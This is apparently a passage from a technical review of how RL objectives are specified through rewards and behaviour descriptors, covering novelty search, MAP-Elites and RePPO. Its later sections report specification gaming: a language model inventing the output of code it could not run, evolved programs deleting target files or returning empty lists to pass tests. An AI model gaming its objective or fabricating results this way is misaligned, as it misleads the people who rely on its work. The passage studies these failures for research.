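| Toss one coin per run and go that way throughout | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
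| Alternate left and right | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A single coin toss has a variance of 0.25, and the average of ten independent tosses has a tenth of that, or 0.025. If the agent tosses only one coin, the share is always 0 or 1, so the squared error is 0.25 in every run.

Which column matters depends on the purpose. If a hundred robots share a policy and should spread evenly over two corridors, one coin toss per robot works, but it doesn't for a single robot that has to patrol both corridors every night. An agent with one state and no memory can't do better than 0.025 in the last column, because alternating requires it to remember its previous move.

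### What memory restores

One could reply that the state in these examples is missing information. On the circular track, the designer can add the direction of the robot's first step to the state and give a reward of 1 for each later step in that direction. "Always left" and "always right" are then both optimal, and every policy that sometimes turns back earns less.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines how far this reply holds. It starts with preferences between distributions over histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done. Four standard axioms, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, constrain these preferences. The first two require that any two distributions can be compared, and that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The third, independence, requires that anyone who prefers A to B also prefers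 a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. The fourth, continuity, requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.

If preferences satisfy these four axioms, each history has a utility, and people prefer whichever distribution over histories has the higher expected utility. The designer can then set the reward for each step to the amount that step raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, though each one may depend on everything that came before.

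A per-step reward requires a fifth axiom, that putting the same first step before two continuations can weaken the preference between them, because of discounting, but cannot reverse it. The same-direction task breaks this axiom because the designer wants the second step to go the same way as the first, so the first step determines which continuation is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that a per-step reward can represent a preference if and only if the preference satisfies all five axioms, provided the discount factor can vary from step to step.

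The need to remember the whole history is a serious objection, since the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length. Abel and colleagues give this as a reason for studying per-step rewards. But many descriptors need only a running total. In the ten-step example, it is enough to add two counts to the state, the steps taken and the steps to the left, which have 66 possible combinations. The agent receives nothing until the last step and then −(*p* − 0.5)², which reproduces the last column of the table. For a two-legged walker, a clock and two contact totals would be enough. In both cases the reward still comes only at the end, which can slow learning.

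Memory also helps with risk aversion. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of preferring a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. A common model of this preference applies a concave function to each run's return, so that further gains count for less. They show that no per-step reward reproduces such a function for all possible trajectories if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Scoring the whole trajectory avoids this limit.

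However, a reward function can't express a target for the average over runs, even if it has memory or scores whole trajectories. If a designer wants the agent to go left half the time, averaged over runs, "always left" and "always right" both miss the target, while choosing between them with one fair coin toss per run hits it. Under any trajectory score, the coin toss earns the average of what the other two policies earn, so it can't score higher than both. The designer's preference for the coin toss violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which any ranking by expected score satisfies.

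Limits on averages do the same. Suppose a character can take a slow route with no lava or a shortcut that puts it in lava 2% of the time, and the limit is 1%. Always taking the slow route is better than always taking the shortcut, which breaks the limit. But taking each route half the time is better still, because it is faster than always taking the slow route and just meets the limit. Bowling and colleagues describe a similar case and conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. One could equally conclude that their notion is too narrow, since people commonly want to limit how often something goes wrong.

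Many ways of specifying an objective fall between a per-step reward and an arbitrary preference. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 formalisms pair by pair. These include reward machines, which let the reward depend on a small memory of past events.

### Keeping several rewards apart

Another reply is to use several per-step rewards without adding them up. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, accepts a policy if each of its returns reaches a set minimum. This solves another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which the agent must take different actions in two states. If the agent alternates between the states and γ is 0.9, the discounted number of times it takes the second action is 4.74 or 5.26 under the acceptable policies, 0 if it never takes that action and 10 if it always does.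 Miura uses one reward to require a count of at least 2 and another, with the opposite sign, to require at most 8, so the count serves as a one-number descriptor with an acceptable range.

Miura proves that enough minimums can separate any acceptable deterministic policies from any unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy shares its occupancy measure with an unacceptable one. The result does not extend to policies that act at random. On the circular track, one such policy picks its direction at random in every cell, and its occupancy measure is exactly halfway between those of "always left" and "always right". Each of its returns is the average of theirs, so it meets every minimum that both meet. A descriptor of individual runs excludes it, because most of its runs change direction.

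Skalse and Abate prove that a designer can merge several rewards into one, while keeping the original objective's ranking of all policies, only if that objective amounts to a fixed weighted sum of the rewards. Outside degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot replace the objectives of maximising the worst of several returns, maximising the number of returns that reach a threshold, or maximising one return once another is high enough.

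Whether a reward function is enough depends largely on whether it must match the designer's whole ranking of policies. If the designer only needs one particular policy to be optimal, and that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, there is always a per-step reward that works, such as one that gives 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement because training rarely finds the optimum in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. A more practical problem is that the designer has to know the policy to write such a reward. Someone who wants a walker to keep each foot on the ground 30% of the time usually doesn't know which joint movements would achieve it, and so can't write a reward for them.

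Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions about what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to the starting point. In a known environment, a per-step reward can express this by penalising every state with no way back, but the same reward may be wrong in another environment. An ordinary descriptor does no better, since it summarises what the agent did, not what it could have done.

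### When a descriptor reduces to a reward

Some descriptors are very close to rewards. A descriptor is additive if it is the expected discounted sum of a signal *m*(*s*, *a*), such as foot contact, over a run. Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations are additive. The greatest height reached in a jump isn't, because it depends on a single moment.

To increase an additive descriptor, the designer can use *m* as the reward. If the objective is a curved function of the descriptor, no fixed reward works in general, but at each point in training there is a reward that improves the policy on that objective.

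Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to train a group of policies that perform well and behave differently. Their method, RePPO, needs no archive. With two policies whose returns *f*₁ and *f*₂ are positive and whose descriptors are single numbers *b*₁ and *b*₂, the objective is

*S* = *f*₁ + *f*₂ − √(*f*₁*f*₂) · *e*, where *e* = exp(−(*b*₁ − *b*₂)²/ℓ²)

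The overlap *e* is 1 when the two descriptors are equal and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by ℓ. Differentiating *S* with respect to the parameters of the first policy gives

∇*S* = *W*∇*f*₁ + *c*∇*b*₁

*W* = 1 − ½√(*f*₂/*f*₁) · *e*

*c* = (2√(*f*₁*f*₂)/ℓ²) · *e* · (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

Here ∇*f*₁ is the usual policy gradient for the task reward *r*. Because the descriptor is additive, ∇*b*₁ is the policy gradient for *m*. The policy gradient is linear in the reward, so ∇*S* is the policy gradient for the single reward *Wr* + *cm*, with *W* and *c* held at their current values. With more policies, *W* and *c* each contain a sum over all the other policies.

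This reward depends on what the other policies do. Suppose both returns are 1, ℓ is 0.5, and the descriptor is the share of time the left foot is down. If the first policy's descriptor is 0.6 and the second's is 0.5, *c* is about 0.77, so the first policy gets a bonus for keeping its left foot down. If the second's descriptor rises to 0.7, *c* becomes about −0.77, and the first policy gets a penalty for the same behaviour.

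*W* can also become negative. With four equally good policies at the same point, *W* is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, so the formula rewards each policy for performing worse. When Hedayatian and colleagues used the exact formula on a simulated humanoid, training collapsed in all three runs, with an average best return of 282, compared with 8,336 for their standard version. The standard version fixes *W* at 1, caps the diversity term and counts only nearby policies, so it only approximates the gradient in the theorem.

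RePPO was compared with four archive-based methods and with policies trained independently for return alone, on four simulated walking tasks. The descriptor was the share of time each foot touched the ground. On the humanoid, RePPO's 32 policies had an average return of 6,130 and a diversity score equivalent to 6.4 distinct behaviours, compared with 6,744 and 1.3 for independent training. The loss of return that came with diversity was much larger on the HalfCheetah task, where RePPO's average return was less than half that of independent training.

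RePPO had the highest product of average return and diversity on all four tasks. This result depends partly on the evaluation, which discarded policies that earned less than 10% of the best return, or 25% for the four-legged Ant. Without that filter, two archive methods were far more diverse on Ant, though many of their policies stood nearly still with different legs raised. Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge that archive methods are still better for covering a whole behaviour space.

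In the submarine game Seaquest, diversity led to a better strategy. Independently trained policies all patrolled near the sea floor. RePPO's descriptor included depth, which pushed some policies upwards, and in four of five runs the best policy stayed just below the surface. RePPO's best score averaged 3,382, against 1,907 for independent training.

Hedayatian and colleagues also trained five versions of each of two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Granite-4.1-3B, on mathematics problems. They rewarded correct answers, and the descriptor measured how much code, self-checking, mathematical notation and list formatting each solution contained. Wrong answers received a neutral descriptor value, so a version couldn't stand out by being wrong in an unusual style. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower than with independent training, at 41.3% for Qwen3 and 55.0% for Granite. A simple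 classifier could tell which of the five versions had written a solution 82% of the time for Qwen3 and 81% for Granite, compared with 41% and 53% after independent training.

The versions differed mostly in presentation, and as a group they solved about as many problems as independently trained ones. One version of Qwen3 put Python code in 92% of its solutions, nearly always after a complete solution in prose. It had no way to run the code, so it made up the output, which matched what the code would print only about half the time. The descriptor measured how much of the text was code, and the model had learned to write more code.

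Using a descriptor removed the part of reward design where someone decides what each line of code is worth. But training still increased a numerical objective, as it would with −(*p* − 0.5)² or the distance to a target, and the model met that objective with code that did nothing to solve the problem.

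## Where has a descriptor done better than a reward?

Some of the clearest successes of descriptors come from deceptive tasks, where a reward can describe the task perfectly but following it leads away from the solution. Others come from cases where nobody knew during training which behaviour they would need later.

### Mazes with dead ends

In the first experiments with novelty search, Lehman and Stanley simulated a robot with six rangefinders, which measured the distance to the nearest obstacle, and four sensors that indicated the direction of the exit. A neural network turned these readings into commands for turning and moving. The robot had 400 time steps, and it solved the maze if it finished within 5 units of the exit.

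They evolved the networks with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. They compared three versions that differed only in the rule for choosing which networks to copy. The first selected robots that finished close to the exit. The second selected for novelty, using each robot's final position as the descriptor and comparing it with its 15 nearest neighbours. The third gave every robot a random score. They ran each version 40 times in each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

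Both mazes have dead ends near the exit. The hard maze is more deceptive because the search has to go through robots that finish much further from the exit before it finds one that gets there.

| Selection | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, about a third of the 56,334 needed when selecting for closeness to the goal. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness did no better than selecting at random, while the successful novelty search runs took 35,109 evaluations on average.

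The comparison is fairly well controlled, since both scores use only the robot's final position and all the robots could sense the direction of the exit. One explanation for the result is that the maze has a limited floor area, so a robot can reach only a limited number of new places before it reaches the exit.

### Removing walls and changing the descriptor

Lehman and Stanley tested this explanation in follow-up experiments published in 2011. They removed two of the hard maze's walls, so that robots could leave it for the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs and selecting for closeness solved it in 2 of 100, a difference that is not statistically significant. Outside the maze, a robot can reach a new position just by heading at a slightly different angle, so the search can keep finding novel behaviour without learning to get past walls.

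Novelty search also solved the enclosed maze with other descriptors. One recorded the robot's position 200 times during the run, giving 400 numbers, and performance did not drop significantly despite the much larger behaviour space. Coarser descriptors also worked. When the descriptor recorded only which square of a 4 × 4 grid the robot finished in, the search needed about 117,000 evaluations on average. This was the slowest of the 24 grids tested, but it was still much better than selecting for closeness to the goal.

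The worst descriptor tested was the distance to the exit, with which novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end 30 units from the exit has the same descriptor as one 30 units away on the correct route. If the search finds the one in the dead end first, the other doesn't count as new, and the search may discard it. Even so, the search succeeded more often than when it used the same distance as its objective.

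In the follow-up's other task, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, sensing only whether each foot was touching the ground. The descriptor recorded how far and in which direction its centre of mass had moved after each second, which gives 30 numbers. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when the search selected for distance. The single best walker from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres for the best from selecting for distance. More than 40% of the runs that selected for distance settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

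This comparison is harder to interpret than the one in the maze because the descriptor included the timing of the movement, while the fitness function used only the distance between start and finish. Lehman and Stanley explained that they left timing out of the fitness function because it would have favoured a particular style of walking. The results of novelty search also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres.

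### A humanoid in a trap

The walking robots' networks had a few hundred connections at most on average. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried novelty with networks of about 167,000 parameters. They used evolution strategies, a method that makes thousands of slightly altered copies of a policy, runs them all, and moves the policy's parameters towards the alterations that scored well. They compared four ways of scoring a copy:

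- by reward alone
- by novelty alone
- by the average of the two, after converting each to a rank
- by an adaptive mixture, which starts with reward alone, gives novelty more weight whenever the best reward has not improved for 50 generations, and shifts back towards reward when it improves

The first task was to make a simulated humanoid walk, with its final position as the descriptor. In one version it walked on open ground, and the reward combined distance with standing up, saving energy and avoiding hard impacts. In the other, the reward was the distance travelled in one direction, and a three-sided enclosure stood a short way ahead in that direction. The table gives the median over 10 runs. Scores in the two columns are not comparable because the rewards differ.

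| Score used in training | Open ground | With the enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 8,098.5 | 5.3 |
| Novelty alone | 6,010.5 | 16.5 |
| Average of both | 6,756.9 | 31.2 |
| Adaptive mixture | 7,923.1 | 37.1 |

With reward alone, the humanoid walked into the enclosure and stayed there in every run. With the adaptive mixture of reward and novelty, it also walked in, but got out once novelty had enough weight. On open ground, with no enclosure to escape, training on novelty reduced the reward by about a quarter. Conti and colleagues point out that the descriptor, the humanoid's final position, does not capture energy use or impacts, so novelty search did not select for improvements in either. They suggest that a richer descriptor might recover the lost reward, but expect that it would be hard to construct and would need even more computation.

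The three versions that used novelty also trained five policies at the same time, with a shared archive. When some policies got stuck in the enclosure, going around it became more novel for the others. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of having several policies from that of novelty, so the results with the enclosure probably overstate how much the descriptor helped by itself.

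### Atari games with memory as the descriptor

Conti and colleagues then used 12 Atari games. At each step, the descriptor recorded the 128 integers in the console's memory, which include things like the positions of the player and the enemies. The policies received only the screen as input. The distance between two episodes was the sum of the distances between their memory states at each step. If one episode was shorter, its last state was repeated until the lengths matched, so longer episodes tended to look more novel.

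Novelty alone beat reward alone in two games, *Q\*Bert* (a median score of 1,234 against 1,075) and *Seaquest* (1,045 against 960). In *Seaquest*, policies trained on reward alone took the submarine to the bottom, shot fish and never came up for air. Surfacing gives up points for a while but lets the game continue. Policies trained on novelty alone learned to surface in all five runs. Those trained on the average of novelty and reward also surfaced, and they shot enemies better, reaching a median of 2,330. The adaptive mixture of the two stayed at 960 because its weights changed too slowly. It caught up when Conti and colleagues let the weights change every 10 generations.

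The average of novelty and reward had a higher median score than reward alone in all five games where reward alone had got stuck. The gains ranged from large (2,979 against 367 in *Frostbite*) to tiny (877 against 872 in *Beam Rider*). The average did worse in six of the other seven games, and in the seventh, *Montezuma's Revenge*, all four versions scored zero. The adaptive mixture beat reward alone in 8 of the 12 games and tied in two.

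These comparisons are within one family of algorithms. DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, scored 11,241 in *Q\*Bert* and 10,564 in *Beam Rider*, about eight and twelve times the best results with novelty, using about a tenth as many frames of play. But in five games, the adaptive mixture scored highest of the seven methods compared.

Conti and colleagues say that choosing an informative descriptor, like an informative reward, is a way to add domain knowledge and bring about particular behaviour. The final position of a humanoid is a good example, since it is hard to keep reaching new places without walking. The Atari memory is a weaker example, because nobody designed it as a descriptor and many differences between memory states have no bearing on good play. Conti and colleagues take the Atari results as a sign that even a carelessly chosen descriptor can help when the algorithm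 combines it with a reward.

### A robot that loses a leg

Descriptors are also useful when the best behaviour changes after training. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built a six-legged robot that finds a new way to walk after it is damaged, without working out what is broken.

The robot has 18 motors, and 36 parameters define a gait. The descriptor has six numbers, each the share of time that one leg spends on the ground. Rounding each number to one of five values gives a grid of 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 of them with the fastest gait it found for each, measured by the distance covered in five seconds. This took 40 million simulated trials and two weeks on a 16-core computer. The simulated robot was never damaged, but the archive includes gaits that barely use a particular leg, and these may still work on a robot that has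 lost that leg.

When the real robot slows down, it treats the speeds in the archive as predictions. It tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures how fast it actually goes. It then corrects its predictions, both for that gait and for gaits with similar descriptors. After the first trial, and leaving out a tiny term for measurement noise, the correction is

new prediction = old prediction + *k*(*d*) · (measured speed − predicted speed)

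Here *d* is the distance in behaviour space between the tested gait and the gait whose prediction is being corrected, and *k* falls from 1 towards 0 as *d* grows. Suppose the archive predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.10. With the paper's settings, the prediction for a gait that differs by 0.25 on one leg falls by about 0.15. It falls by 0.08 if the difference is 0.5, and by only 0.01 if the difference is 1. One bad trial can therefore rule out many similar gaits. The robot keeps testing gaits, slightly favouring those with uncertain predictions, until a tested gait reaches 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

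Cully and colleagues tested the robot undamaged, with a makeshift repair, and with four kinds of damage: a shortened leg, an unpowered leg, a missing leg and two missing legs. They used eight separately generated archives and ran each one five times per condition, for 240 runs. In the four damage conditions, the robot typically needed 8 trials and 66 seconds to recover. Damage slowed a standard hand-designed gait from 0.24 metres per second to between 0.03 and 0.05, while the gaits the robot found reached between 0.17 and 0.24.

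A fixed gait is a weak baseline because it cannot adapt. In a more informative comparison, the same kind of trial-and-error search ran directly on the 36 parameters, with no archive, and failed to find working gaits. Cully and colleagues conclude that reducing the search to a small behaviour space was key. The choice of behaviour space mattered much less. Results were similar when the descriptor recorded how the body tilted and turned, and even when it was six numbers picked at random from 63 candidates.

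Cully and colleagues also tested an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. The descriptor was the gripper's position, and for each position the archive kept the arm configuration with the most even joint angles. They built the archive without using the bin's location, so the same archive would work for a bin anywhere within reach. For 12 of 14 kinds of damage, the arm got within 5 centimetres of the bin's centre in every run. For the other two, it succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs. In those two cases, the arm configurations that would have worked were too different from any in the archive, which the researchers attribute mainly to the descriptor's simplicity.

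*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor, reset-free trial and error, which also searches an archive built in advance by MAP-Elites. Both methods rely on the assumption that some of the gaits that work well on an intact robot with many joints will still work on a damaged one.

### Archives trained by reinforcement learning

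MAP-Elites improves large neural networks slowly because it alters them at random, so newer methods increasingly use reinforcement learning to improve the policies in the archive. In *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to make these policies more varied by giving each one a mask that switches off part of its network, a separate critic (a second network that estimates future reward and guides training), and a matching store of past experience.

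They compared this method with seven other archive methods on four simulated robots. The descriptor was the robot's average speed and the share of time its feet touched the ground, with these two measures divided into a grid of 2,500 cells. They gave each method a million simulator steps per robot and repeated each experiment five times.

| Robot | Best return, new method | Best return, strongest rival | Cells filled, new method | Cells filled, strongest rival |
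|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,634 | 3,408 | 406 | 347 |
| HalfCheetah | 13,326 | 4,897 | 634 | 581 |
| Walker2d | 4,548 | 2,574 | 787 | 623 |
| Ant | 5,171 | 2,152 | 619 | 486 |

The strongest rival differs from column to column. The paper reports the same return, 2,574, and the same standard deviation for the method PGA-MAP-Elites on both Walker2d and HalfCheetah, so at least one of the two entries is probably a mistake.

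All the methods in the table build archives, so it doesn't compare archives with ordinary training on reward. A second experiment comes closer to that comparison. Zuo and colleagues froze the archives and then specified a target range of speed and foot contact. They tested one policy from each method and, if that failed, one backup. To succeed, the robot had to cover a required distance while staying within the range. They also tested TD3 and SAC, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, with a single policy each, trained only for return.

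On Hopper, the new method succeeded in every task. When Zuo and colleagues removed any one of its five main components, the success rate fell to between 71% and 81%. TD3 and SAC could succeed only when the requested behaviour happened to be close to the one they had learned.

The test shows that training for return alone does not prepare a robot for such requests. However, TD3 and SAC were trained without any information about the requests. A stronger baseline would be a separate policy trained with a reward for each requested range, or a single policy that takes the range as an input. If the requests were known in advance, either might do as well as an archive. The experiment also doesn't measure the drawbacks of diversity, such as the loss of return that Hedayatian and colleagues found on HalfCheetah.

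### What the successes have in common

In the hard maze and the humanoid's enclosure, the reward was deceptive, and the descriptor directed the search towards places that looked worse by that reward. Novelty should also help when reward is sparse, meaning that an agent rarely receives any, because it distinguishes between behaviours that all earn nothing. There is less evidence for this, however. The clearest test among these experiments is *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are very rare, and novelty earned no points there.

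The damaged robot and the requests for a particular speed both required choosing a behaviour after training. A reward for speed worked well on the intact six-legged robot. The archive was useful because the fastest gait for six legs is not the fastest for five, and because the engineers did not have to predict which leg would break.

Almost all of these experiments still used a fitness or a reward to judge the result. Lehman and Stanley compared their walking robots by distance travelled. Conti and colleagues kept the policy that had earned the highest reward during training, even when they trained on novelty alone. Cully and colleagues used speed both to fill the archive and to choose from it, and Zuo and colleagues kept the policy with the highest return in each cell. The maze experiment came closest to using no fitness or reward, since novelty search needed only a test for whether the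 robot had reached the exit.

The experiments also relied on fast simulation. Forty million trials of five seconds each add up to more than six years of continuous walking, which would be impractical on one real robot. Conti and colleagues ran about 8 million simulated episodes to get the humanoid around its enclosure. Their Atari runs used about 2 billion frames each, or roughly a year of play at the console's normal speed. These runs took about two hours because evolution strategies can spread the work over many processors.

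## Where does specifying behaviour by descriptor fail?

Novelty search solved the enclosed mazes largely because a search that keeps finishing in new places eventually reaches the exit. Many descriptors are not connected to the task in this way.

### When new behaviour isn't better behaviour

*Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and colleagues, 2015) found that the performance of quality-diversity algorithms depends on how well the descriptor is aligned with quality. In its simple maze, a misaligned descriptor often only slowed the search. *Quality Diversity*, by the same group, tested two descriptors in harder mazes. One was the robot's final position. The other recorded which compass direction the robot faced most often in each fifth of its run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible values, all of which a robot can produce without reaching the exit.

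The small maze had one trap, around the starting point. The two large ones chained several mazes, each about as hard as Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, and had a strict time limit. The researchers ran each of 15 versions of the search 20 times in each maze. In the small maze, every version found the exit in every run. In both large mazes, every version that used only direction made less progress than a plain search for closeness to the exit. In the harder of the two, only one of these versions reached the exit, finding two solutions in 20 runs. Every version that used final position, alone or alongside direction, did better than the plain search.

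The aim of these experiments was to collect a good robot for each of the 1,024 direction patterns. Quality-diversity researchers usually search with the descriptor they want to see in the archive, which here meant searching for new direction patterns. This worked well in the small maze, though three of the 20 MAP-Elites runs filled many of their cells with poor robots, most of which just drove around inside the trap, even though every cell was filled. In the hardest maze, searching by final position produced a better collection of direction patterns than searching by direction, because a good robot for any pattern has to get through the maze, and searching for new patterns doesn't train robots to do that.

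*Quality Diversity* remedies this by searching with both descriptors at once. The best version rewarded new final positions and new direction patterns, and compared the quality of robots only if their direction patterns were similar. It produced the best collection, or tied for best, in all three mazes. But the best searches by final position alone were better at solving the hardest maze.

This remedy requires an aligned descriptor, and it may be hard to know whether a descriptor is aligned. The researchers suggest testing whether novelty search with the candidate descriptor beats a plain search for fitness. They also describe two signs of alignment: each descriptor value should go with a narrow range of fitness, and neighbouring values should have similar best fitness. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, the distance to the exit has both signs, since it determines fitness exactly. It also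 passes the test, since novelty search with this descriptor beat the plain search, yet it was the worst descriptor the researchers tried in that maze.

### Which policies to treat as the same

*Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) gives a theory that explains this result. Once novelty search has found one policy, it tends to ignore others with the same descriptor. This saves effort if the policies' descendants are equally likely to reach any given fitness, but otherwise the search may discard the policy that would have led to the solution. Distance to the exit is a poor descriptor for this reason, because it doesn't distinguish robots in dead ends from robots on the correct route.

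Kistemaker and Whiteson tested the idea on an artificial task. Each candidate was a set of four points on a 100 × 100 grid. All four started in the same corner, and each mutation moved every point by up to three cells in each dimension. The goal was to get the first point to the opposite corner, and the other three were irrelevant. They ran each version 70 times, with up to 2 million evaluations per run.

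With the first point's position as the descriptor, the search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. Folding the grid along the diagonal from start to goal, so that each pair of mirror-image positions had the same descriptor, cut the average to 27,427. Mirror-image positions are equally far from the goal, so treating them as the same did not hurt the search. Folding the grid along the other diagonal produced a behaviour space of the same size, but it gave the goal the same descriptor as the start, and only 6 of the 70 runs succeeded.

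The theory is hard to apply because calculating a policy's prospects is infeasible in any realistic task. Anyone who knew the prospects of every policy would already know which policy was best. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the task. They find this ironic, because novelty search ignores fitness, yet choosing its descriptor requires some knowledge of what affects fitness.

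The choice of descriptor seems to matter much less for the six-legged robot, where Cully and colleagues got similar results with six descriptor coordinates picked at random. This is possibly because walking on six legs is much less deceptive than these mazes, so keeping the fastest gait in each cell produces good gaits however the cells are defined. That would fit the advice in *Quality Diversity* that a misaligned descriptor may be good enough when searching for fitness alone consistently solves the task.

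### What the descriptor leaves out

Suppose two robots cross a room and stop at (3, 4), but one breaks a vase on the way. If the descriptor is the final position, novelty search gives them the same score, and training a policy to reach (3, 4) doesn't penalise breaking the vase. MAP-Elites puts both robots in the same cell and keeps the faster one, which may well be the one that broke the vase. If so, a person who looks through the archive afterwards can't choose the other robot, because the algorithm has already discarded it.

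One remedy is to add a coordinate for whether the vase broke. This works for a target or a limit, since the designer can require an intact vase. In novelty search, it can encourage breakage, because once the archive is full of robots that left the vase intact, breaking it counts as new. A better option is minimal criteria novelty search, a variant by Lehman and Stanley that Kistemaker and Whiteson describe, which sets the novelty of any individual that fails a minimum standard to zero. If the standard includes an intact vase, robots that break it score zero and the search does not favour them.

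Either way, the designer has to think of the vase. Lehman argues that anticipating every such side effect is often unrealistic and at best tedious. Recording side effects can also make the archive grow quickly. With ten breakable objects, each either broken or intact, it would need 1,024 cells for every final position, one for each combination.

He mentions two more general approaches from machine learning. One penalises any change to the environment, and the other has the agent settle for a good-enough result, on the theory that extreme optimisation often causes side effects. Neither requires a list of fragile objects. But a cleaning robot is supposed to change the room, so someone still has to specify which changes are acceptable.

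A reward function that omits the vase has the same problem, so this isn't a reason to go back to rewards. But it does limit what we can conclude from the successes of descriptors. Lehman points out that the simulated worlds in evolutionary robotics usually contain only what the task needs, such as walls and a light switch. Negative side effects are often impossible in these worlds because the robot can't damage itself or anything else of value.

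### Meeting the description in an unintended way

Cully and colleagues' archive of gaits for the six-legged robot had a cell for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground. They assumed it would stay empty, but Lehman and colleagues report that the search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Flipping over didn't count against the gait because the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, so that it measured the gait only once it had settled.

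Lehman and colleagues class this as an unexpected but valid solution, unlike the creatures that fell over instead of walking. Whether it is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. A robot with damaged feet might need this gait. But suppose a designer specifies zero foot contact to get a robot that leaps across the floor. The elbow-walking robot's descriptor, (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), matches the target exactly, so the training objective from earlier, the average distance to the target, is zero. No other behaviour can score better, so the objective does not push the robot towards leaping.

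A target descriptor can therefore be gamed in the same way as a reward. Training reduces the distance to the target by whatever means turns up first, and Lehman and colleagues note that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what the experimenter had in mind. A descriptor that recorded contact for every part of the body would rule out hopping on elbows, but the robot might still match it in some other unintended way.

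Limits and tests have the same weakness. Lehman and colleagues collected several examples from automated program repair, where evolution alters faulty programs until they work:

- In one experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One program deleted the files, after which it and all the other programs received perfect scores.
- In another, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use. Some programs met the limit by sleeping forever.
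- A third used tests that checked whether a program's output was in sorted order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which passed because nothing in it was out of order.

The researchers in these cases didn't call their measures descriptors, but the measures have the same form as a target, a limit and a pass-fail test. Hedayatian and colleagues used an explicit descriptor, and one of their language models satisfied it by writing useless code.

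Gaming can also defeat an experiment's purpose when nobody asks for a particular value. In another case that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the search found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper's fingers open, and the arm then held the box firmly and carried it to many places.

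An archive limits the damage from an unwanted trick, which can take over only the cells whose descriptions it meets. The elbow-walking gait displaced none of the ordinary gaits, whereas in a search with a single objective, one successful trick can take over the whole population. People can also inspect the archive before using it. Cully's team found the elbow-walking gait because they wondered how that cell could be full and watched a video. But they had about 13,000 gaits, and a trick in a less surprising cell could easily go unnoticed.

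Experimenters usually add a coordinate or a rule after each surprise, as they do with rewards. People can also judge the behaviour during the search, but Lehman notes that they get bored and tired, so this is difficult on a large scale.

### Too many dimensions

Adding coordinates helps with both omissions and gaming, but it enlarges the behaviour space. With 10 bins per dimension, a space of d dimensions has 10^d cells. The table compares this number with the 40 million simulated trials that Cully and colleagues used. Its last column gives the number of bins per dimension that would keep the total to 10,000 cells.

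| Dimensions | Cells with 10 bins each | Most that 40 million trials could fill | Bins per dimension for 10,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | All | 100 |
| 6 | 1 million | All | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.4% | 2.5 |

The real shares would be even lower than these, because most trials land in cells that already contain a policy. The grid can also become too large to fit in memory. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues calculate that a grid with 50 dimensions and only two bins per dimension would have 1.13 × 10¹⁵ cells and take about 4 petabytes to store, even when empty.

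Using fewer bins keeps the grid small, but it can stop the search. Kistemaker and Whiteson grouped the positions in their artificial task into larger and larger squares. When mutations moved a point by up to 3 cells, performance dropped sharply as the squares grew from 2 cells wide to 5. The drop came between widths of 5 and 10 cells for mutations of up to 6 cells, and between 10 and 20 for mutations of up to 12. When a square is wider than a mutation, most mutations inside it don't change the descriptor, so the search wanders at random until it crosses into the next square.

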